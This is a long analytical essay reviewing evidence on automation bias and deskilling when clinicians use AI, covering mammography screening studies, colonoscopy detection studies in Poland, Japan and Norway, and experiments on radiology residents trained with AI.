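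A still larger US study, ASSURE, compared 208,891 scans read with AI to 370,692 read without it. The ASCO Post's *Large AI Breast Cancer Screening Trial Increases Detection Rate* reports that a second expert could also review suspicious scans, so some of the gain may have come from that extra review.

None of these single-reader studies found the fall in detection that the Nottingham result might suggest. Field studies of CAD found no such fall either, with the number of cancers detected almost unchanged.

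### From the laboratory to 10,000 women

We can use the Johns Hopkins figures to estimate what the Nottingham result would mean in practice. At Johns Hopkins, the AI missed 15 of the 171 cancers that doctors diagnosed, or 8.8 percent. It had rated eight of those women as low risk, and for the other seven it had marked the wrong place or nothing. If 10,000 women were screened and 70 had cancer, an AI with the same 8.8 percent miss rate would miss about 6 of the 70 cancers.

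If radiologists' sensitivity on those 6 cancers fell by 32 percentage points, as in Nottingham, they would miss about 2 more than they would have missed alone:

70 × (15 ÷ 171) × 0.32 ≈ 2.

The AI would correctly mark the other 64 cancers. To make up for the 2 it had caused them to miss, radiologists would need to find 2 more of these 64, a gain in sensitivity of about 3 percentage points. That is plausible, since the reader study by Gommers and Verboom's team found a gain of 5.5 points, though it fell just short of statistical significance.

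Much of the difference between laboratory and clinic therefore comes from how often the AI is wrong. The Nottingham researchers chose their cases so that the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, or 35 percent. With that mix, a 32-point fall in radiologists' sensitivity on the cancers the AI missed lowers their sensitivity for all cancers by about 11 points. With the Johns Hopkins mix, the same fall lowers overall sensitivity by about 3 points, even though radiologists could be reacting to each missed cancer in the same way.

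Field studies cannot rule this reaction out because its effect would be too small for them to detect. Two extra misses per 10,000 women would amount to about five cancers in the whole Johns Hopkins study. Even if AI had no benefit that could mask the loss, a trial would need roughly 2.7 million women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it from the number of cancers found. In MASAI, about ten more women in the AI group would have their cancers missed. Those cancers might later appear as interval cancers, but chance alone can easily change the number of interval cancers by that much.

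Even when AI improves a program's overall results, these losses are worth reducing, because changing how the software presents its findings might prevent them while keeping the gains.

### Cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed

The estimate of two extra misses could be too low. The 171 cancers at Johns Hopkins match the number that radiologists found at screening, so the 15 AI misses include only cancers that a radiologist caught anyway. The count leaves out any cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed. Automation bias would cause such misses, so the more harm it did, the more the count would understate the AI's errors.

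The Nottingham results allow a rough correction. The typical reader using AI there found 39 percent of the cancers that the AI had missed. If that was also true at Johns Hopkins, the 15 cancers that radiologists caught would be 39 percent of the roughly 38 that the AI missed. Adding the 156 that the AI marked gives 194 cancers, of which it missed about 20 percent. In the example with 70 cancers, the AI would now miss about 14, and radiologists using it would miss 4 or 5 more of those than they would alone. To make up for this, they would need a gain of about 8 percentage points on the other cancers, which is much harder to achieve than 3.

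Data from London suggest that AI and human readers often miss the same cancers. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, ran a Google AI system on past mammograms from two centers and followed the women for 39 months. Radiologists had found 352 cancers at screening, and another 136 appeared as interval cancers. The AI, the first human reader or both had flagged 32.4 percent of the interval cancers, so both had missed the other 92 or so. Those make up 19 percent of all 488 cancers, close to the corrected figure above.

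But many of those 92 cancers may have been invisible on the mammogram or started growing afterward. Nobody could have found those cancers then, so the AI's failure to flag them did no harm. The relevant number is how many cancers the AI missed that a radiologist reading alone would have caught, and it probably lies between the two estimates.

Warren and colleagues also recorded the opposite error. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, or in one center whenever either wanted a recall, a pair of readers made the final decision. These pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed only later, with interval cancers or at the next screening. In 36 of the 84 cases the researchers could check, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the readers had good reason to doubt it. In most of the others, the AI had correctly located at least one cancer and the readers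 still dismissed it, an error called automation neglect. In a screening program, automation neglect can prevent as many early diagnoses as misplaced trust in the AI.

The choice of test cases also makes the Nottingham figure uncertain. Nottingham's readers could find 71 percent of the AI-missed cancers on their own. If the cancers that AI misses in practice are usually harder to see, radiologists reading alone would find fewer of them and have less sensitivity to lose. But the Nottingham readers saw the AI make many mistakes within 60 cases, which should have made them wary. A radiologist whose software is nearly always right gets no such warning, so her sensitivity could fall by more than 32 points. The figure also comes from only 14 cancers and from readers who all did the unaided round first.

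### How the rarity of cancer affects readers

Two-thirds of the women in the Nottingham set had cancer, compared with about 7 in 1,000 at a screening clinic. A radiologist who has seen a hundred healthy women in a row may search the next mammogram less carefully, with or without AI. If so, radiologists working without AI find a larger share of cancers in laboratory experiments than they would in a clinic. The experiments would then overstate the harm when the AI misses a cancer and understate the benefit when it marks one correctly.

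Sorting mammograms by risk changes how often a radiologist can expect to find cancer. At Johns Hopkins, radiologists found 98 cancers per 1,000 women whom the AI rated as elevated risk and 0.5 per 1,000 among those it rated as low risk. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would read about 3,000 low-risk ones and find one or two cancers among them.

Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists in MASAI the risk scores to create what they call a "beneficial bias", with fewer false alarms among low-risk women and fewer missed cancers among high-risk women. On average this makes sense, since the same faint shadow is more likely to be cancer in a woman with a high score. But the rare woman who has cancer despite a low score is worse off, because the radiologist needs stronger evidence before recalling her. MASAI tested the scores together with the marks and the change in the number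 of readers, so it does not show how much the scores contributed.

Radiologists sometimes stay vigilant even when the AI gives a low score. At Johns Hopkins, they recalled 8.5 percent of the women whom the AI had rated as low risk. Of these nearly 1,300 women, eight had cancer, so the radiologists caught cancers that the AI had missed but made about 160 recalls for each one. Swedish radiologists, who recall only 2 percent of all women, may react to a low score quite differently.

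Because cancer is rare, an AI's negative results also look more impressive than they are. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that an AI's low-risk results were correct about 99.8 to 99.9 percent of the time, but calling every mammogram normal would be right 99.3 percent of the time. A radiologist who hears only the first figure may trust the software too much.

None of the field studies separated the effect of cancer's rarity from the effect of AI. Researchers could separate them by giving radiologists the same AI errors in two sets of mammograms, one with many cancers and one with few, and comparing how often they caught the errors. The set with few cancers would have to be very large, which is probably why most experiments use sets with many.

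### Why good results with AI do not measure unaided skill

All of these studies measured how many cancers radiologists found while the AI was running, so good results could hide a loss of unaided skill. Sánchez concludes that researchers should measure performance both with and without AI rather than infer one from the other.

MASAI has the same problem, even though its radiologists also read thousands of mammograms without AI. The same people read for both groups during the same months. If working with AI had weakened their unaided reading, the standard group would have had worse results, and AI would have looked more helpful than it was. The trial had no third group of radiologists who never used the AI, so it could not have detected this.

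The gap between the groups widened during the trial. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. The totals for the whole trial imply rates of about 7.2 with AI and 4.5 without it among the remaining 26,000 or so. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the AI and coming to trust it more, which would explain the rise in the AI group. A loss of unaided skill could explain the fall in the other group, but that fall amounts to only seven or eight cancers and could easily be chance.

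The trial was also a weak test of deskilling. A die roll assigned radiologists to sessions without AI about half the time, so they kept practicing reading without it. The trial lasted only 20 months, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience reading screening mammograms. Radiologists in a program that uses AI for every mammogram get no such practice, and new staff may never have read without AI.

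A study that tested for deskilling by comparing cancer detection rates would need about 300,000 women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 5.0 to 4.5 cancers found per 1,000 women. A more practical test would have radiologists read the same set of past mammograms with the AI off, before a program adopts it and again some years later.

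## Colonoscopy in Poland: detection rates after doctors grew used to AI

No published study appears to have tested practicing radiologists in this way. The most cited evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often experienced doctors found precancerous growths without AI before and after their clinics started using it. The rate fell by about a fifth. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by the science news service Scimex, called this "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling." But the patients also changed between the two periods, and newer studies from Japan and Norway found no fall.

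### What the Polish study compared

The growths are called adenomas, and removing them can prevent cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The AI, made by Olympus, marks suspected growths on the live video.

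Four Polish clinics introduced the AI between November 25 and December 14, 2021, as part of a trial called ACCEPT. From then on, the date of the colonoscopy determined whether the AI was on. Budzyń and colleagues reviewed records from September 2021 to March 2022. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years of experience.

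| Period | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after doctors grew used to AI. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before (0.53 to 0.89). Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most.

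The doctors did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths. The detection rate for advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, stayed at about 6 per 100 colonoscopies. The doctors found six cancers before they began using AI and eight afterward in colonoscopies without it. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline in detection.

### Why the before-and-after comparison was not randomized

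The study took place inside a randomized trial but was not itself one. Assignment by date began only after the AI arrived, so it supports the comparison between 22.4 percent with the AI off and 25.3 percent with it on. The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent compares different patients in different months, and patients were not randomly assigned to those periods. Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford University, also points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI were part of the random assignment.

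The clinics in the study kept using the AI on some days, and all 19 doctors were highly experienced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal Endoscopy, is therefore also wrong to say that detection fell after the clinics withdrew the AI and that it fell most among less experienced doctors.

### Whether the patients changed

Differences in patients' age and sex explain little of the fall in detection. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and the doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 percent of younger ones. But if the share of patients aged 60 or over had dropped by ten percentage points, the detection rate would have fallen by only about two. The second group also included more men, who have more adenomas, and this should have raised the rate slightly.

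A bigger concern is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022. The clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. People who had been waiting may have had less urgent problems and fewer adenomas. The records are too incomplete to check this, because the reason for the colonoscopy is missing in 37 percent of the cases without AI.

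The results with the AI on offer a clue. If the later patients had as many adenomas as the earlier ones and the AI helped, the rate with AI should have been above 28.4 percent. It was 25.3. In an earlier randomized trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same device raised detection by about 20 percent in relative terms. If it did so here, the rate to expect from these patients without AI would be

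25.3 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 21 percent.

The doctors' actual detection rate was 22.4 percent. By this calculation, they did about as well without AI as expected for patients with fewer adenomas, so they had not lost skill.

The same figures also fit deskilling, if the doctors had become less careful on all days and the AI made up for only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. This cannot explain the whole benefit. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a study that gave AI to randomly selected US veterans' facilities. Doctors at the other facilities had less opportunity to become dependent on AI, yet it still raised detection, according to the American Gastroenterological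 Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

Sánchez also mentions the season as a possible explanation. Adenomas grow over years, so winter would not change how many people have them, but it could change who comes to the clinic. A heavier workload might also have made the doctors hurry, but the extra patients partly replaced screening patients, so the doctors may not have been busier overall. The time they spent withdrawing the camera would help show whether they hurried, because most of the inspection happens then, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it.

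### Where the fall was largest

The fall in detection varied widely between clinics and doctors. Detection fell from 39.7 to 27.6 percent at the clinic with the highest initial rate and from 29.4 to 21.0 percent at the next highest. At the other two clinics, it fell from 22.9 to 19.0 percent and from 21.7 to 20.9 percent. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

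Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain the large falls at the best clinics, since an unusually high rate over three months is probably partly luck. This can explain why rates fell most at the top clinics, but not why the average for all four fell, since rates at clinics with bad luck should have risen.

Without the top clinic, the overall fall would be 4.5 points instead of 6.0, and could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.08 in a simple comparison). Much of the evidence therefore depends on results from one clinic during one winter. This doesn't refute the study, because removing the most extreme clinic after seeing the results will weaken almost any finding.

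### What kind of loss it might be

Research on lost skills in other jobs mostly concerns tasks that people have stopped doing. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had relied on automated software for more than ten years. By the time they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and his co-authors compare their result with research on airline pilots, whose manual flying skills declined with heavy use of automation.

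The Polish doctors still did 47 percent of the later colonoscopies in the study without AI, and the second period lasted only about three months. After nearly three decades of experience, they are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. If AI did cause the fall in detection, a change in attention or habit is a more plausible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

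An eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues gives some support to this idea. Doctors watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes over a shorter distance when AI was marking the growths. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov of Sheba Medical Center in Israel argue in their letter that such doctors are looking for the AI's marks instead of growths. But the experiment did not test whether the narrower search continued after the AI was turned off.

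In another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their effort to other parts of the job. A doctor who expects AI to spot growths might spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. If so, some other part of their work should have improved. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure most of these tasks, and the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not rise.

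Both letters recommend regular practice with the AI off. This is sensible, but the Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days, and if the fall in detection rates was a real loss of skill, those days did not prevent it. Practice might have to include feedback on what the doctor missed, which an ordinary day without AI does not provide.

In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to determine whether the effect is real. Lenharo's article is less cautious, stating that the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities."

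### Studies from Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese center from 2021 to 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI, so the doctors worked both with and without it, as in Poland. The analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before the AI arrived continued to improve at detection without it, and the others showed no significant change.

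Three years is much longer than three months, but doctors may improve over that time for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill. Another problem is that the research team included developers of the AI.

A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI, and also found more large adenomas there. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Alternatively, sicker patients may have gone to the rooms without AI. The study was not randomized, although the researchers matched the two groups on known characteristics. If sicker patients did go to those rooms, they would have raised the detection rate without AI, which could hide a modest loss of skill.

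In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested what happened when doctors stopped using AI altogether. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more.

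| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after AI than before it. The less experienced doctors appear to have improved, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for the kinds of patients they saw. From the start to the end, detection rates fell for three of the six experienced doctors and rose for the other three.

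The results for experienced doctors don't rule out a moderate loss. The odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the one in Poland. Several things could also have kept a loss from appearing. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The measure left out growths smaller than 5 millimeters, and some of the Polish fall may have been in small adenomas. For the less experienced doctors, ordinary improvement over two years could have canceled out a loss, and three of the seven performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

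Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing that could reconcile the two studies. When the researchers measured the Polish doctors' work without AI, the doctors were still using it on other days. The experienced Norwegian doctors' last phase came, on average, about four months after their phase with AI. A habit of relying on AI might fade once a doctor stops using it. If so, the Polish result would be a temporary effect rather than lasting deskilling. Testing this would require measuring the same doctors while they alternate between working with and without AI, and again some months after they stop using it.

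A still better study would randomly assign clinics to use AI or not for a year, then have all of them work without it for a few weeks. The veterans' facilities have already done the first half. About three-quarters of the 124 doctors there who answered a survey said they used AI in more than 80 percent of screening and follow-up colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

### What carries over to radiology

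Endoscopists and radiologists both search images for small abnormalities, and AI can take over part of that search. Radiologists could therefore develop a habit of waiting for the software's marks too.

However, an endoscopist also has to produce the images. She steers the camera behind folds, washes the bowel wall and decides how fast to withdraw. AI can mark only what the camera shows. If the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas because they withdrew the camera faster or looked behind fewer folds, a radiologist reading a mammogram could not make quite the same mistake. She already has the whole image in front of her, although she can still look at it too briefly.

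Other differences could make the problem worse in radiology. The Polish doctors often practiced recognizing adenomas because they found them in about one patient in four, whereas breast radiologists find cancer in fewer than one woman in 100. Radiologists also have no days without AI if their hospital runs it on every scan.

Skill is also easier to measure in radiology. Nobody can repeat a colonoscopy on the same patient under the same conditions, so Budzyń and colleagues had to compare different patients. Radiologists can read the same stored images before and after a hospital adopts AI, which removes the main weakness of the Polish study.

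### The missing test of practicing radiologists

There seems to be no direct evidence about radiologists who have used AI for months. The only such study Sánchez found in any specialty was the Polish one, but his search was not exhaustive. He chose studies by judgment and did not include the Japanese or Norwegian work, so he could have missed a study of radiologists too.

*Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a recent case study of a Swedish hospital, also concludes that more research is needed on whether, and how much, deskilling occurs in radiology. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a recent review about staff who perform ultrasound scans, found no direct evidence of deskilling among them either.

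The closest studies in radiology, Lehman's study of CAD and the MASAI trial, did not measure how well the radiologists read before they first used the software. Researchers have hardly looked for deskilling in radiologists, so the lack of evidence doesn't mean that radiologists have kept their skills.

### How regular tests could supply the data

Britain already has much of what such a study would need. People who read mammograms for its breast screening programs regularly take part in PERFORMS, a scheme in which they judge past mammograms with known answers and compare their results with their colleagues'. If they take these tests without AI, the scores track their unaided skill, starting before their clinics adopt AI.

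Clinics will probably adopt AI at different times, so researchers could compare the change in scores among readers who have started using it with the change over the same months among those who have not. This would account for differences in difficulty between test sets, because both groups would read the same images. Choosing at random which clinics start first would strengthen the comparison. Repeating the test every year would show whether any loss lasts or grows.

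This would take far fewer people than comparing cancer detection rates, which would require hundreds of thousands of women to detect a loss of roughly 7 percentage points in sensitivity. If a typical reader's sensitivity varies by about 10 points from one test to the next for reasons unrelated to AI, about 32 readers in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 7-point loss. Detecting a 3-point loss would take about 175 in each group.

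Readers know when they are being tested and expect to see many cancers, so they will probably search carefully. If AI mainly makes people less attentive on ordinary days, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, their test scores could stay the same while they miss cancers in the clinic.

Hospitals could measure everyday attention by hiding the AI's output on a small random share of scans until the radiologist has signed her report. Before the result reached the patient, the software, and ideally a second radiologist, would check those scans for anything she had missed. Comparing these results with her test scores over time would help distinguish inattention from lost skill. If she misses more in the clinic but still does well on the test, she has probably become less careful. If she does worse on both, she may have lost some of her ability to recognize disease, which reminders to pay attention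 would not be enough to restore.

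## Radiologists in training who learn with AI

The Polish doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Residents, doctors training to become radiologists, have not yet built the skill that comes with such experience, and they may fail to acquire it if AI does part of the reading from the start. In a few experiments, trainees learned with AI and were then tested without it. They did about as well as other trainees or better, but they had used AI on 200 cases or fewer, a tiny part of a residency.

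### How a resident learns to read

*Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (Verdone, Cardall and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional method, in which a resident drafts a report and a senior radiologist corrects it and explains the changes. Over thousands of cases, the resident learns what disease looks like and how much healthy people vary. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that mistakes are especially useful because a learner can see from them where her own rule for deciding fails.

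Suppose a resident misses a small pneumothorax, and her senior points out the thin line at the edge of the lung. She will probably check that edge on the next X-ray. If software had marked the line first, her report would have been correct, but she might not have learned to look there.

AI can weaken or strengthen each step, depending largely on when the resident sees its output.

| Step | How AI can weaken it | How AI can strengthen it |
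|---|---|---|
| Seeing many cases | It clears normal scans or sends abnormal ones to senior staff | It picks practice cases, including rare diseases |
| Searching the image | It marks findings before the resident has looked | It later points out what she overlooked |
| Making a first attempt | It drafts the report | It offers a second reading to compare with hers |
| Getting corrections | A busy senior leaves the correcting to AI | It explains what the senior changed |

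The supply of cases is a particular concern in Britain, where many training programs expect residents to report a certain number of plain X-rays each year. *Radiology AI training and assessment* (2025) raises the possibility that too few will remain if AI sends abnormal X-rays to senior staff and eventually reports clearly normal ones by itself. The remaining cases could also give trainees a distorted idea of what is normal.

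AI projects can also give trainees more cases to learn from. Clefts of the lip and palate affect about one birth in 700, so a trainee sees few of them on ultrasound. Zhang, Huang and colleagues collected images of 1,139 affected fetuses while building an AI system, and used some of the images to teach 24 trainees and junior radiologists (*Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education*, 2026).

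A resident under time pressure can easily skip making a first attempt and look at the AI's answer instead. *Can and Cannot of AI*, a 2025 American College of Radiology blog post, warns that residents could get into the habit of letting AI read complex cases before they submit their own reports. Its author tries to work on any task for at least five minutes before asking AI for help.

### Why a learner might not notice the problem

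Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that AI could slow learners' progress without their knowing it. People develop a skill by doing the thinking that a task requires, and an AI assistant does some of that thinking for them. With the assistant, their results improve and the work feels easier, so they have little reason to suspect that they could not do it alone.

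They also describe three illusions that AI may encourage. A learner may think she understands the task better than she does. She may believe she has considered every possibility when she has considered only those the AI showed her. She may also assume the AI is objective, although it can reproduce biases in its training data.

This is a theory, and the paper includes no experiment on radiologists. The theory predicts that if researchers randomly assigned learners to practice with or without a good AI, the AI group would do better while the software was on and might do worse once it was off.

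Much of the supporting evidence comes from airline pilots. In a study by Casner and colleagues, pilots who had long relied on autopilot could still scan their instruments and control the plane by hand fairly well, but had become much worse at keeping track of their position and handling instrument failures. Those pilots had first learned to fly manually, so the study is only indirect evidence about people who never gain the skills at all. Macnamara and colleagues think AI designed to teach people to work alone is unlikely to hinder learning. They worry more about training that prepares people only to work with an assistant.

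### Eight residents and the AI's mistakes

In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had four first-year and four third-year residents at a large hospital in Brescia, Italy, score 150 chest X-rays for the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia. The residents scored each of six lung zones from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 18. The researchers measured the residents' errors against scores that five experienced radiologists had agreed on.

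Each resident scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI scores they could click to see, and 50 with the AI's scores already on screen. When they had the choice, residents asked for the AI's scores in 70 percent of cases, more often for mild and moderate disease than for severe disease.

Residents' average error fell significantly in both AI conditions (p < 0.001). Agreement among residents, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.665 without AI to 0.788 with AI on request and 0.813 with AI always visible. The three conditions used different X-rays, but easier images probably do not explain the improvement, because experienced radiologists had made slightly larger errors on the two sets that residents scored with AI.

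Residents who copy the same AI will agree with each other even when it is wrong, so higher agreement is not always a benefit. When the AI's total was off by between two and three points, the residents' errors grew almost in step with the AI's. When it was off by more than three, their errors stopped growing. Savardi and colleagues call this resilience, and it suggests that residents noticed gross mistakes. But on those X-rays they were off by an average of 2.88 points with AI on request and 2.75 with AI always visible, more than the two points the hospital's experts had set as the largest acceptable error. The residents did not score those X-rays without AI, so it is unclear how much of their error came from following it.

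The researchers did not test the residents without AI afterward, so the study measured neither upskilling nor deskilling, despite its title. A resident who copied every score from an accurate AI would do very well in such a study without learning anything.

Other studies of trainees have the same limitation. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of RADHawk, a program that recommends relevant information to trainees as they write reports. Trainees who used it finished each case 162 seconds sooner, and their accuracy scores were 14 percent higher. But the researchers measured both while the trainees still had the program, so Li and colleagues do not count the gains as lasting learning.

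### Trainees tested with the AI off

The most direct test on radiology residents involved eight people, who all first read 150 chest X-rays alone. One group then read 200 more with detection software as a second reader, while an equally skilled group read the same 200 without it. Sensitivity was 53 percent with the software and 43 percent without. When both groups then read another 150 X-rays without software, sensitivity was 44 percent in the group that had used it and 46 percent in the other.

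The software therefore helped the residents only while they were using it. It did not clearly harm their unaided reading, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of six percentage points to a gain of four. Neither group had improved much from the starting median sensitivity of 43 percent, so reading 200 X-rays apparently taught them little, with or without AI.

A study by He and colleagues found that AI could teach beginners. In two randomized experiments, 576 medical trainees new to radiology judged whether nodules on chest CT scans were cancerous. In the first, some trainees attended a 25-minute workshop in which AI outlined the nodule in each of ten cases, listed its features and estimated the chance of cancer. Others attended the same workshop without the AI's output. On 30 new scans without AI, the first group was right 71.0 percent of the time, 3.2 points more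 than the second group's 67.8 percent. Trainees who had AI only during the test were right 75.5 percent of the time, 7.7 points more than the second group.

In the second experiment, one group of trainees read the first 15 scans with AI and the next 15 without it. Contrary to what Macnamara and colleagues feared, these trainees were right on 87.7 percent of the later scans, compared with 77.8 percent for those who had never had AI.

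That gain may have been larger because the trainees who practiced without AI apparently had no one to tell them whether they were right. The AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly, so the trainees who had it could use its predictions as a rough answer key. A resident whose senior already corrects her work would probably gain less.

After the workshop, trainees who had learned with AI raised fewer false alarms, but their sensitivity was about 4 points lower. The difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. Their mistakes also overlapped enough to make a second opinion less useful. A majority vote among three of them would have been right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 79.7 percent if their errors had been unrelated. In the second experiment, trainees who had used AI on the first 15 scans made more varied mistakes.

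He and colleagues suggest that AI helped because the trainees could still see the whole scan, had to make their own decision and could win a prize for accuracy. They contrast this with a study in which students used a chatbot that gave complete solutions to mathematics problems and did worse once they lost it. An AI-drafted radiology report is more like those solutions than an outlined nodule is, because a resident can sign it without working anything out. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that residents can learn well by editing drafts.

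The number of practice cases may also matter. The scoping review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes one experiment in which medical students got better at identifying hip fractures after training with AI on 100 cases. In another, students who trained with AI on only 15 chest X-rays did no better than a control group. The second task was also harder, because chest X-rays can show many different abnormalities.

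### Using AI to explain a senior's corrections

At New York University, Verdone and colleagues used AI at a later step, after the resident had drafted a report and a senior radiologist had corrected it. GPT-4o compared the two versions and explained the resident's mistakes. The resident still makes the first attempt, and the explanations could make the correction more useful, since senior radiologists often have little time to explain their changes.

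The researchers had GPT-4o look for common problems in 5,000 pairs of breast-imaging reports. It flagged unclear descriptions in 35 percent of the residents' drafts and a missing important finding in 28 percent. Four senior radiologists and four residents then checked its feedback on another 100 pairs. GPT-4o's assessments matched the seniors' majority view in about 90 percent of cases on whether findings were missing or added, and on whether the resident's BI-RADS grade fit the resident's description. They matched in 78 percent of cases on the use of technical terms. The eight readers rated the feedback helpful in 87 percent of their evaluations.

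Those ratings do not show that anyone learned, because residents could find the feedback helpful and still make the same mistakes the next month. GPT-4o compared only the text of the reports and treated the senior's report as correct, so it could not point out a cancer that both doctors had missed.

Verdone and colleagues suggest storing the feedback to track each resident's progress. These records would be an easy way to measure unaided skill as long as residents write their own drafts, but if they start from AI drafts, the records will measure how well they edit.

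### What educators propose, and what researchers have tested

The most common proposal is to have residents read first and see the AI's answer afterward. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) recommends this so that trainees learn to compare their reasoning with the AI's. Pesapane lists it first among nine skills for residents in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* He also wants residents to write a one-line note whenever their read differs from the AI's, so that after a year the department knows where its software fails.

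In Pesapane's experiment, reading the image before seeing the AI's answer gave little protection against wrong advice, but it does make residents practice searching the image. Residents in the eight-resident experiment also read first, and they showed neither a benefit nor a clear loss. That experiment compared reading first with having no AI, so it does not show whether residents learn more this way than when they see the AI's answer immediately.

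Pesapane notes that none of his nine skills is about finding the cancer, and he thinks machines increasingly outperform people at narrow detection tasks. Wu puts more weight on independent reading, because a doctor can't safely hand over a task unless she knows enough to recognize when the machine is wrong. Wu's point applies especially to cancers the AI doesn't mark, which a resident can find only by searching the image herself.

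A second proposal is for residents to practice on the AI's mistakes. ACR describes teaching sessions in which residents review scans that the hospital's AI flagged for bleeding in the brain, and explain why they agree or disagree. This might help beginners most, who were the easiest to mislead in Dratsch's mammography experiment.

In *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource in a micro-course*, Fu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested conflicting AI grades as a teaching tool with 52 ultrasound residents in China. Their AI graded each view of a thyroid nodule separately and sometimes gave the same nodule different grades. In a 90-minute class, a teacher used these conflicts to prompt residents to compare the views, choose the most representative one and justify a final grade. A control group discussed the same 20 cases without the AI's grades or these prompts.

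Both groups then graded 20 new cases without AI. Residents who had discussed the AI's conflicts got 14.2 right on average, compared with 12.5 in the control group. Four weeks later the averages were 12.5 and 11.7, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's prompts alone may have produced the early gain, and they suggest testing repeated sessions.

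In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* (2026), a randomized trial, first-year residents who used the chatbot and then discussed the material with a teacher had the highest exam scores shortly afterward. Teaching may also explain this result.

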